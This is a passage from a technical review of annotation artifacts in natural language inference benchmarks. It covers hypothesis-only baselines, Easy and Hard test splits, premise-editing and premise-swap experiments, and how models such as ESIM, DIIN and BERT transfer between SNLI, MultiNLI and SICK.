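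Potts offers a reason why some signal would remain even with ideal writers. General sentences follow from more premises than specific ones do, so general hypotheses are more likely to be entailed and specific ones are more likely to contradict the premise. "An animal is moving" follows from far more captions than "A beagle is catching a frisbee" does. This must account for part of the effect, but the editing experiment suggests that the part is small. Entailments there also had to be no more specific than their premises, and the hypothesis-only score was only about seven points above a third.

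### Correct examples in a skewed sample

None of this makes any particular example wrong. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" does contradict a premise in which she is selling them, and inferring from a caption about a dog in a field that an animal is outdoors requires knowing that dogs are animals. Poliak and colleagues add that give-away words do not invalidate a dataset. They were not surprised to find them, because people asked to produce material freely tend to repeat one another.

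A hypothesis-only score therefore measures a property of the data. It shows that a model could get half or more of SNLI right without the premise, but ESIM or DAM might still reach the same answers by comparing the two sentences.

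## Full models on easy and hard test examples

Models that see the premise may not use the clues that a hypothesis-only classifier finds, so Gururangan and colleagues checked the models' test scores for signs that they do. They ran fastText on the hypotheses of each test set and called the examples it got right *Easy* and the ones it got wrong *Hard*. They then retrained DAM, ESIM and DIIN on the original training data, premises included, and scored each model on both subsets. A model that depends on clues in the hypothesis should do much worse on the Hard examples, where those clues led fastText to a wrong answer.

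| Test set | Model | All | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 23.0 |
| SNLI | ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| SNLI | DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 20.7 |
| MultiNLI matched | DAM | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 | 29.5 |
| MultiNLI matched | ESIM | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 | 26.9 |
| MultiNLI matched | DIIN | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | DAM | 72.1 | 85.7 | 56.2 | 29.5 |
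| MultiNLI mismatched | ESIM | 73.1 | 85.2 | 58.9 | 26.3 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | DIIN | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 | 22.4 |

The overall SNLI scores are all lower than the published ones, but the gap between the easy and hard subsets is many times larger than that difference. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on annotation artifacts and that the field had overestimated how well they recognise entailment.

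In *Grounded Textual Entailment*, Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) trained their own LSTM on hypotheses alone. It scored 68.5% on the whole SNLI test set and 25.6% on its Hard subset. Guessing would score about 33% on the Hard subset, because its 3,261 pairs are spread almost evenly over the three labels. DAM scored 69.4% on this subset, so it must have used the premise for many of the pairs.

If clues were all or nothing, as in the earlier reckoning, about a quarter of the Easy SNLI examples would be lucky guesses and no easier than the Hard ones. Let $g$ be DAM's accuracy on the other three quarters, whose hypotheses give the label away. Then

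$$0.75\,g + 0.25 \times 69.4 = 92.4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g \approx 100$$

ESIM and DIIN also come out within half a point of 100. On this simplified account, each model is almost always right when the hypothesis reveals the label and right about 70% of the time otherwise.

### Where the better models gained

The split also helps to test the claim that progress on these datasets was illusory. If newer models had only become better at exploiting hypotheses, their gains should have come from Easy examples. A gain in overall accuracy is the gain on each subset weighted by its size. DIIN beat DAM by 1.8 points on SNLI, where fastText put 67% of the examples in the Easy subset:

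$$0.67 \times (93.4 - 92.4) + 0.33 \times (72.7 - 69.4) \approx 0.7 + 1.1 = 1.8$$

Hard examples are a third of the test set but account for about 60% of DIIN's lead. The same calculation can be done for other pairs of models. Vu and colleagues compared a plain LSTM encoder with BiMPM, a model that matches each word of one sentence against the words of the other. Liu and colleagues reran six models, from InferSent to RoBERTa, and scored them on both Gururangan and colleagues' Hard subset and a hard subset of their own.

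| Comparison | Test set | Overall gain | From Easy | From Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIIN over DAM | SNLI | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| DIIN over DAM | MultiNLI matched | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| DIIN over DAM | MultiNLI mismatched | 4.4 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| BiMPM over LSTM encoder | SNLI | 4.9 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| RoBERTa over InferSent | SNLI | 7.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The parts do not always add up exactly, because the published scores are rounded. In every comparison, most of the gain came from examples that a classifier given only the hypothesis gets wrong, so the better models did improve at using both sentences. Their overall scores still overstated this ability, since DIIN scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set but 72.7% on the examples that fastText could not guess from the hypothesis.

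DAM already classified 92.4% of the Easy SNLI examples correctly, so later models had little room to improve there. DIIN removed similar shares of DAM's errors on SNLI, 13% on Easy examples and 11% on Hard ones. The difference was large only on MultiNLI's mismatched set, where DIIN removed 8% of DAM's errors on Easy examples and 19% on Hard ones.

The ranking of the three 2016–2017 models depends on whose code produced the scores. Liu and colleagues' implementation of DAM scored 72.0% on the Hard SNLI examples, 2.6 points above Gururangan and colleagues' implementation, and their ESIM scored 75.2%, higher than Gururangan and colleagues' DIIN. DIIN's 3.3-point lead over DAM on Hard examples is not much bigger than the difference between the two implementations of DAM. The 13-point rise from InferSent (69.3%) to RoBERTa (82.7%) is much too large to attribute to differences between implementations.

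### What else makes an example Hard

The accuracy gap between the Easy and Hard subsets may partly reflect wrong labels as well as a model's reliance on the hypothesis. The Hard examples are the ones fastText misclassified using only the hypothesis, and some of those errors can occur because the label is wrong. If a worker wrote a typical contradiction but the pair ended up with the label *entailment*, fastText would probably miss it, and so would a model that understood both sentences.

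One of the hard examples that Liu and colleagues present looks mislabeled. The premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis describes a gentleman "with no chest hair". The gold label is entailment, although a man without a shirt may well have chest hair.

Two studies found mislabelled examples among those that full models find hard. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability that RoBERTa gave to each training example's gold label after each pass through the data. Examples whose probability stayed low often turned out to have the wrong label. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measured how much seeing the input raises the probability that a fine-tuned model gives to the gold label, and found mislabelled pairs among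 the most difficult in SNLI.

Other pairs are ambiguous. According to *MERGE* (2025), every model it covers missed the same 30 problems from SNLI and MultiNLI, and human annotators had disagreed substantially on 66% of them. In one, the premise describes a man and a woman signing copies of books, and the hypothesis is "Two people sign copies of their latest novel". Three of five annotators chose entailment, but the premise does not state whether the book is their latest.

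The evidence that wrong labels are concentrated in the Hard subset is weak. Vu and colleagues checked 527 SNLI test pairs by hand, 176 of them Hard. They judged the gold label wrong for 7% of entailments, 16% of contradictions and 2% of neutral pairs in the whole sample, compared with 6%, 10% and 1% among the Hard pairs. With about sixty Hard pairs per label, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, but their results don't suggest that wrong labels explain a 20-point gap.

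Hard examples can also contain clues to the wrong label, which is why Vu and colleagues' hypothesis-only LSTM did worse than chance on them. A model that relies partly on the hypothesis alone would lose accuracy on these examples even if it read both sentences fairly well. The Hard score is therefore probably lower than the model's accuracy would be on examples with no clues.

Testing a model without SNLI fine-tuning is a partial check on how much of the gap comes from the examples themselves. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested RoBERTa, which was fine-tuned for NLI, and GPT-4o, which was not, on 276 Easy and 285 Hard SNLI pairs. RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the Easy pairs and 83.1% on the Hard pairs, a drop of 15.8 points. GPT-4o scored 96.3% and 85.6%, a drop of 10.7 points, even though it was much less likely to have learned the habits of SNLI's crowd workers.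 This suggests that a large part of the gap comes from ordinary difficulty. However, the samples are small, and GPT-4o's pretraining data may have included SNLI.

The choice of classifier also changes which examples count as Hard. Liu and colleagues defined their subsets using phrases that occur with one label more than 80% of the time in SNLI's training hypotheses. An example is easy if every such phrase in its hypothesis is associated with the gold label, and hard if every one is associated with a different label. Examples with no such phrases, or with conflicting ones, belong to neither subset, so the two subsets cover about a fifth of the SNLI test set. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on this hard subset and 82.7% on the one from Gururangan and colleagues. DAM scored 62.1% and 72.0%, respectively.

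Choosing examples to defeat a stronger model makes the problem worse. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with each of 18 models as the filter. AFLite trains many weak classifiers on a model's internal representations and discards the examples that most of them get right. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI's full development data, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. Annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining examples, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. A fastText classifier that never sees the premise is a much milder filter, but it selects examples on the same principle.

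Deleting the Easy examples from the training data does not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues considered this approach and gave the word "no" as a counterexample. Once the contradictions containing "no" are gone, the word appears mostly in entailments and neutral pairs, so it becomes a clue to those labels instead. Deleting Easy examples would also remove examples that teach valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

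Liu and colleagues tested a related approach by removing every SNLI training example that contained a phrase strongly associated with a label, which left 44% of the data. Compared with training on a random sample of the same size, training on this filtered set raised ESIM's accuracy on their hard subset from 64.2% to 68.8%, but lowered it from 97.2% to 88.2% on their easy subset and from 85.9% to 83.8% overall. ESIM had evidently been using the phrases, though some of the lost accuracy may have come from legitimate knowledge of word meanings.

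### When the hypothesis-only test finds nothing

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two artificial versions of SNLI to show that a hypothesis-only classifier can completely miss clues that depend on both sentences. Their paper, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, uses "partial-input baseline" for any classifier that sees only part of each example.

In one version, they copied each hypothesis three times, gave the copies the three different labels, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, because identical inputs have conflicting labels, while a model with the premise can read off the answer. A classifier given only the premise would find this trick at once. In the other version, they added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, with the label fixed by the combination:

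| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code word alone predicts the label. A model given both can label every example correctly without understanding English.

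Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% given only the hypothesis and 74.6% given the premise's last noun as well. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only version missed. With the full premise, BERT scored 88.3%.

In one example, the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" contradicts a premise in which a boy smiles at the camera. The classifier needed only the word "camera" from the premise to answer correctly, apparently because people in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because a person would learn nothing useful from the noun alone. Another of their examples, in which the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys, is less clearly an artifact, because the noun is weak but real evidence from the premise. The 15% therefore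 probably includes both artifacts and crude inference.

Hard examples are therefore free only of the clues that one classifier could find. Ignatev and colleagues suspected that word overlap was another clue. For each premise, they ranked the three hypotheses by how many words and phrases each shared with it, then labelled the one with the most overlap entailment, the next neutral and the last contradiction. This rule was right for 44.6% of their Hard pairs and 39.1% of their Easy ones, although the difference could be due to chance in samples of fewer than 300.

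### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), researchers usually test whether a model uses a cue by evaluating it on new examples that break the cue, or on examples from annotators whose writing it has not seen. The most direct way to break a cue in the hypothesis is to change the premise so that the same hypothesis needs a different label.

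Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare a trained model to a student whose exercises made cheating possible. The student would have to cheat if given only half of each question, but might still learn to solve the problems properly when given whole questions. Their RoBERTa model scored 70% on SNLI from hypotheses alone and 91% with both sentences.

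They selected test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises of 300 of them. In one example, the original premise had a little girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label changes to entailment. One researcher wrote the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answer. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy when it receives both the premise and the hypothesis, with 50 examples for each change of label.

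| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited pairs. The word-counting model got 16% when retested on them, so surface features still predicted the old labels, but RoBERTa usually didn't follow them. RoBERTa was about as accurate on 300 edited examples from a related task, judging whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that models might be ignoring the premise, but not proof that they are.

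Their figures also show that the hypothesis still influenced RoBERTa's predictions. The model was 18 points less accurate on the edited pairs than on the ordinary test set, and it recognised only 42% of the neutral pairs that the researchers had turned into entailments. SNLI's workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a detail, so the model may have kept treating the detail as a sign of neutrality after the new premise confirmed it. Some of the drop could also come from edited pairs whose labels people would disagree on.

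Ignatev and colleagues replaced every premise with "Something is happening", leaving the hypothesis as the only useful information. RoBERTa then matched the original label for 51.4% of Easy pairs and 28.1% of Hard ones, so the hypothesis influenced its answers. But it had scored 98.9% on the Easy pairs with the real premises, so it needed the premise for nearly half of the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve.

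How often a full model agrees with a hypothesis-only model is less informative. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that an ELECTRA model with 89.3% accuracy on SNLI gave the same answer as a hypothesis-only version on 49.85% of examples, and treats this as a measure of bias. But a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only version exactly as often as that version was right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only version's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, so the agreement rate could be above or below a perfect model's.

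In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automatically replaced the premise in examples that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction with one from another example chosen at random. The two sentences are then almost certainly unrelated, so the model's answer should change to neutral. The score is the percentage of answers that change. They excluded SNLI because it treats both sentences as descriptions of the same photo, which makes many unrelated captions contradict each other. Neutral was the right label for only 70% of the 50 swapped SNLI pairs they checked.

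Twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answers between 46.9% and 81.8% of the time when the premise changed. On RTE, a small dataset from the older entailment challenges whose hypotheses reveal much less about the answer, the rate was between 97% and 100%. But strong clues did not always lead models to ignore the rest of the input. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, a model given only the question scored up to 98.5%, yet the full models changed their answers at least 97% of the time when the passage changed.

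RoBERTa-base, the model Srikanth and Rudinger used, scored 73.4% on the MultiNLI swap test and 73% on their edited SNLI pairs. The tests differ, so the match is partly coincidence. Despite the similar scores, Srikanth and Rudinger describe a model that uses the premise effectively, while Elazar and colleagues describe MultiNLI models as inattentive to it. Much of the disagreement is about whether to emphasize the three quarters of cases in which the model follows the premise or the quarter in which it does not.

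The swap test would not catch a model that equates word overlap with entailment, because unrelated sentences share few words. It does catch a fault that ordinary accuracy misses. GPT-3 changed its answer on 92.9% of swapped MultiNLI pairs when given only instructions. With nine labelled examples in its prompt, it changed its answer on only 62.0%, even though its ordinary accuracy improved. When Elazar and colleagues retrained T5-large with extra pairs that had a random premise and the label neutral, its swap score rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the MultiNLI development set stayed at 89.3%.

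## Models trained on one dataset and tested on another

Training a model on one NLI dataset and testing it on another gives researchers thousands of test examples with almost no extra work, while rewriting premises by hand produces a few hundred at a time. The clues that one group of workers left in their sentences should be less useful on sentences from elsewhere, so a model that relies on those clues should lose accuracy. Accuracy on the second dataset is then a rough substitute for $A_{\text{task}}$, the model's accuracy on inference problems in general.

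### Six models and three training sets

In 2015, Bowman and colleagues trained one network on SNLI and tested it on SICK. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) extended the experiment to six models. They trained each model on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on the two combined. They tested it on SNLI, MultiNLI's matched development set and 9,840 pairs from SICK, which they considered too small to train on.

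BiLSTM-max and HBMP encode each sentence separately. BiLSTM-max follows InferSent's design, and HBMP stacks several BiLSTM-max layers. ESIM aligns the words of the two sentences. KIM also does this and adds information from WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between words. ESIM + ELMo is ESIM with word vectors from a pretrained language model, and BERT-base is the smaller version of BERT. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the training set to the left of each arrow and the test set to the right.

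| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MultiNLI | SNLI → SICK | MultiNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → SNLI | MultiNLI → SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 54.1 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 54.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 47.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 50.9 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 51.4 |
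| BERT-base | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 55.0 |

Every model lost accuracy on every dataset it had not trained on, with losses ranging from 3.6 to 33.7 points and averaging 24.9. BERT did much better than the other models when transferring between SNLI and MultiNLI, but no better on SICK. Models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together scored between 54.5% and 59.1% on SICK, about the same as models trained on SNLI alone.

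The average loss of 24.9 points depends on the choice of tests. Eighteen of the 30 comparisons use SICK, and they average a loss of 29.9 points. The other twelve, between SNLI and MultiNLI, average 17.2.

About 57% of SICK's pairs are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would score about 57%. Only BERT trained on both datasets clearly beat that, scoring 59.1%.

### Two ways to measure a drop

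Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared each transfer score with the model's accuracy on held-out data from its own training set. They appear to have copied four of those baselines, the SNLI scores of HBMP, ESIM, KIM and ESIM + ELMo, from the original papers. Their results table cites those papers, and ESIM's 88.0% matches the score Chen and colleagues published. They call the BiLSTM-max and BERT scores their own baselines. The MultiNLI and combined baselines have no citations, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis presumably ran those themselves too.

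Baselines copied from earlier papers can exaggerate a drop, because reruns often score lower than the published figures. The effect here is probably a point or two, small next to losses of 24 to 34 points. The transfer scores all came from new runs, which used the original code with its default settings for HBMP, ESIM, KIM and BERT.

The choice of baseline matters more when models are trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, where the reported drops are only 3.6 to 11.1 points. Each drop is the difference between a model's score on MultiNLI and its score on SNLI, the easier dataset. ESIM trained on MultiNLI lost 10.4 points by this measure, but it scored 21.6 points lower on SNLI than ESIM trained on SNLI. The table gives the range over the six models for both measures.

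| Direction | Drop from accuracy on own dataset | Shortfall against the same model trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MultiNLI | 14.9 to 30.4 | 8.5 to 17.6 |
| MultiNLI → SNLI | 3.6 to 11.1 | 10.0 to 22.3 |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded from the smaller drops that training on several genres helps. When the test set is held fixed, the order reverses, and the models trained on MultiNLI are further behind. But that measure is also biased, because a model trained on SNLI can use SNLI's clues when it is tested there, and SNLI has more of them than MultiNLI. Neither measure gives clear evidence that training on several genres makes a model more general.

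### Fourteen test sets

Any single test dataset has its own peculiarities, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, tested SNLI-trained models on 14 datasets and averaged the scores. The 14 include both halves of MultiNLI, SICK, and most of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues used to test their hypothesis-only network.

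For comparison, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 19 handcrafted features. These measure how similar the two sentences are, for instance through shared word sequences, relative length and the distance between their average word vectors. No feature identifies a particular word, so the forest cannot learn that "nobody" suggests a contradiction.

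Seven of the 14 datasets use three labels and the other seven use two, such as entailment and non-entailment. The last two columns give the average for each group.

| Model trained on SNLI | SNLI | All 14 | Three-label sets | Two-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 32.8 | 47.1 | 35.0 | 59.3 |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 66.9 | 45.8 | 35.3 | 56.2 |
| Random forest | 54.0 | 53.2 | 44.4 | 62.0 |
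| LSTM | 72.7 | 49.0 | 42.1 | 55.9 |
| InferSent | 83.7 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 55.0 |
| DiSAN | 84.3 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 55.3 |
| HBMP | 84.2 | 54.2 | 51.1 | 57.2 |
| DAM | 83.1 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 56.6 |
| BiMPM | 84.3 | 55.2 | 52.7 | 57.6 |
| DIIN | 86.1 | 55.3 | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| ESIM | 87.5 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| BERT-base | 90.6 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 62.6 |

The random forest beat the LSTM, InferSent and DiSAN (an attention-based sentence encoder) on average across the 14 datasets, although InferSent scored almost 30 points higher than the random forest on SNLI. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these networks had learned patterns specific to SNLI that may even hurt their performance on other datasets.

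The forest's advantage came from the two-label datasets. There it was only 2.7 points better than always giving the most frequent label, and every network except BERT did worse than that baseline. On the three-label datasets, the forest scored six points below InferSent. Its accuracy was nearly the same on SNLI (54.0%) and the benchmark (53.2%) partly because the benchmark mixes both kinds of dataset. On the three-label datasets alone, its accuracy fell by almost ten points.

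Some of the sets are also harder than the average suggests. On DPR and WNLI, which require working out what a pronoun refers to, every model scored about 50%, the same as guessing, which narrows the gaps between the models' averages. The ranking of the networks is still informative. ESIM and DIIN, which match words across the two sentences, stayed ahead of most encoders on both SNLI and the benchmark, but they led InferSent on the benchmark by only about three points.

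Zhang and colleagues used validation data from the 14 datasets to decide when to stop training, which should have made these scores slightly higher than pure transfer scores. The results on MultiNLI and SICK roughly agree with those of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. ESIM scored 62.2% on matched MultiNLI and 57.0% on SICK, and BERT scored 73.7% and 56.4%.

### Clues that do not carry over

A drop in accuracy has at least three possible causes. The datasets may contain different artifacts, their texts may differ in subject and style, or their annotators may have understood the three labels differently.

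The best evidence on artifacts comes from the hypothesis-only classifier. Zhang and colleagues' version of fastText, trained on SNLI's hypotheses, scored 66.9% on SNLI, 43.7% on matched MultiNLI and 34.3% on SICK. FastText trained on MultiNLI scores 53.9% on matched MultiNLI, so SNLI's clues give about half the improvement over chance that MultiNLI's own clues do. Negation presumably carries over, while "sleeping" and "cat" are much less useful outside photo captions. The SNLI clues don't help on SICK.

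Full models must therefore lose whatever they gained from those clues, but this explains only part of the drop. Gururangan and colleagues' ESIM scored about 15 points lower on SNLI's Hard subset than on the full test set, so losing all help from clues in the hypothesis would lower its score by roughly that much. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' ESIM scored 28.8 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI, even though some clues still work on MultiNLI. The 15-point estimate leaves out clues that depend on both sentences, which could account for more of the drop.

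Training methods that discount clues in the hypothesis also produced small gains. Zhang and colleagues applied five of them to a bidirectional LSTM that scored 30 points lower on the benchmark than on SNLI, and its average benchmark score rose by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

### Texts of a different kind

New genres hardly lower scores within MultiNLI, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis pointed out that one could treat SNLI as another genre missing from MultiNLI's training data. The large losses between the two datasets are therefore surprising, though a model trained on photo captions may not know the language of a government report.

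Results on SICK are evidence against genre as the main cause. SICK's sentences, like SNLI's, come from captions of everyday scenes, so if a shared genre helped much, models trained on SNLI would do much better on SICK than models trained on MultiNLI. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' results, training on SNLI instead of MultiNLI raised SICK scores by three points on average and slightly lowered HBMP's score.

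In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open language models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples of SNLI or MultiNLI. They left out every neutral pair so that any differences in how datasets define neutral would not affect the results. The models only had to tell entailments from contradictions, so guessing would score 50%.

After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model tested scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MultiNLI. When trained on MultiNLI instead, it scored 89.0% on MultiNLI, only three points higher. Across all seven models, training on SNLI's captions instead of MultiNLI lowered the MultiNLI score by 0 to 6.5 points. Most of the drop from SNLI to MultiNLI therefore came from MultiNLI being harder, and the change of genre in training had little effect.

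This result doesn't transfer directly to ESIM or BERT. A model given 128 examples is unlikely to learn the workers' habits, and the models in this experiment had already been trained on a great deal of varied text. Each score also comes from three runs, and some varied by more than ten points between runs.

### Different rules for the same labels

SICK's annotators had no rule like SNLI's for deciding whether "a man" in one sentence was the same person as "a man" in the other. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes how SICK's creators simplified picture captions, used rules to generate variants of each one, for instance by adding a negation, and paired the resulting sentences. Five crowd workers then judged each pair, without knowing where the sentences came from and with only a short example of each relation to guide them.

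Many labels depend on the missing rule about whether both sentences describe the same scene. In SNLI, Bowman and colleagues treated both sentences as descriptions of a single photo, so a sentence about a man folding a tortilla contradicts one about a man unfolding it. If the sentences could describe different men, the pair would be neutral.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined a random sample of errors and suggested that SICK has a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to logical contradiction. In one pair, one sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves and the other a child lying on a road covered with dead leaves. BERT trained on SNLI labeled the pair a contradiction, which is correct under SNLI's rule, but SICK's label is neutral.

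Other pairs suggest that SICK is inconsistent as well as narrow. *NeuralLog* (2021), which describes a system that combines neural networks with logic, reports that SICK labels the tortilla pair neutral but labels "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is not playing a guitar" a contradiction. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' sample, a sentence about a cowboy riding a horse and one about a cowgirl riding a horse are labeled neutral, but sentences about a blond child and a dark-haired child going down a slide are labeled a contradiction. No single rule about whether the two sentences share a subject would give both labels. Kalouli and colleagues also found pairs in which workers judged that one sentence contradicted the other but not the reverse, which is logically impossible. They traced most of these to indefinite articles.

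Some SICK labels are wrong. *MonaLog* (2019), a paper on another logic-based system, describes a hand-corrected set of 3,016 SICK pairs in which 409 labels (about 14%) changed. These pairs were not a random sample, because earlier correctors had concentrated on suspicious cases. Kalouli and colleagues add that a later check of about 400 disputed pairs found problems with roughly 100 of the corrections. Even a 14% error rate across the whole dataset could not explain a 30-point loss.

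The models may also rely on word overlap, a shortcut that fails on SICK. According to *Improving Generalization by Incorporating Coverage in Natural Language Inference* (2019), SICK's neutral pairs share many words. In one, the first sentence describes a woman taking eggs out of a bowl, and the second describes a woman cracking eggs into a bowl. High overlap is much more typical of entailments in SNLI and MultiNLI, so a model trained on those datasets might label such pairs as entailments.

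The type of error helps distinguish these explanations. A model that follows SNLI's rule should label SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions, and a model that relies on overlap should label them as entailments. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list nine neutral SICK pairs that BERT or HBMP got wrong. BERT labeled all four of its pairs as contradictions, while HBMP labeled two of its five as contradictions and three as entailments. Nine pairs are very few, but Bowman and colleagues' SNLI-trained LSTM had also labeled many of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions.

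Accuracy alone would not reveal such a pattern. Suppose that a model labelled every entailment and contradiction in SICK correctly and got only a quarter of the neutral pairs right. Its accuracy would be

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.25 \approx 0.57,$$

which is also the score of a program that always answers "neutral".

The labels in SNLI and MultiNLI probably match much better. Williams and colleagues had worried that a rule suited to concrete photo captions would fail on abstract text, and were surprised that MultiNLI's annotators agreed with each other as often as SNLI's had. This agreement is evidence that MultiNLI's annotators shared one definition of the task, and weaker evidence that SNLI's annotators used the same definition.

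### What would separate the causes

Moving a model from one existing dataset to another changes several things at once, as the table shows for ESIM. The first row uses figures from Williams and colleagues, and the others use figures from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis.

| Comparison | Source of premises | How the hypotheses came about | Labelling rule | ESIM's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched → mismatched | Different | Same | Same | 0.2 |
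| SNLI → MultiNLI | Different | Similar task, different workers | Similar | 28.8 |
| SNLI → SICK | Similar captions | Rules, not workers | Different | 33.7 |
| MultiNLI → SICK | Different | Rules, not workers | Different | 28.9 |

Every comparison with a large drop involves at least two changes, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. SICK also has far more neutral pairs than the balanced training sets, which by itself would lower the score of a model that had learned equal prior probabilities for the three labels.

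A better design would change only one thing between the training and test data. MultiNLI's mismatched set changes only the genre. To study artifacts, researchers can keep the same premises and annotators and change only the writing task, as Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues did when they had annotators edit sentences instead of writing new ones. Training a model on data from one writing task and testing it on data from the other would then show how much the model relied on artifacts specific to the first.

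The obvious way to test the effect of labelling rules is to relabel the same sentences under a different rule and score the same trained model against both sets of labels. Two projects have produced suitable material. One is the Japanese version of SICK in *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity* (2022), which has new labels from annotators who were told that both sentences describe the same situation. Each pair had three annotators, who all agreed on 70.1% of the 9,927 pairs. Testing a model trained on English data on this set would change the language as well as the labelling rule.

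Kalouli and colleagues relabelled the whole English dataset. They kept the original label where logic-based programs agreed with it, and labelled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand over two years. Under their guidelines, annotators treat the two sentences as being about the same people and events wherever possible. They found that written guidelines could not settle every case, and that neural models' scores differed markedly on the new labels.

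Relabelling may not improve the SNLI-trained models' scores, though. Among the pairs that Kalouli and colleagues accepted automatically, 4,274 kept the label *neutral*, roughly three quarters of SICK's original neutral pairs. Some of those labels may be mistaken, because the programs answer "neutral" whenever they find no proof. SNLI also defines contradiction more broadly than Kalouli and colleagues do. They label a woman walking and a woman dancing as neutral, since she could do both at once, while SNLI's workers could assume that the sentences describe different photos and label them a contradiction.

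Several versions of SICK are now in use, so anyone reporting a score needs to specify the version. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) lists the original, a corrected version, one with new annotations for logic and common sense, and one with no neutral pairs. The last version, like Boglioni and colleagues' datasets, avoids the disputed boundary between neutral and contradiction but covers only two of the three labels.

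### Pretraining and newer models

BERT's advantage over ESIM was 16 points when both were trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, and 14 points in the other direction, but less than three points from SNLI to SICK. A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model words and constructions that photo captions lack, which it needs to apply SNLI's labels to new text. Pretraining does not teach it that SICK's annotators used the labels differently. A better model might even apply SNLI's rule to SICK more consistently and get the same pairs wrong. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis similarly suggest that pretrained models transfer well only when the datasets are similar enough.

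Later models have followed this pattern. In *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023) repeated the transfer tests with RoBERTa-base, using five random seeds for each result. They also tried SWAG, which tracks the model's weights during training and averages the predictions of 20 models sampled from around the mean of those weights.

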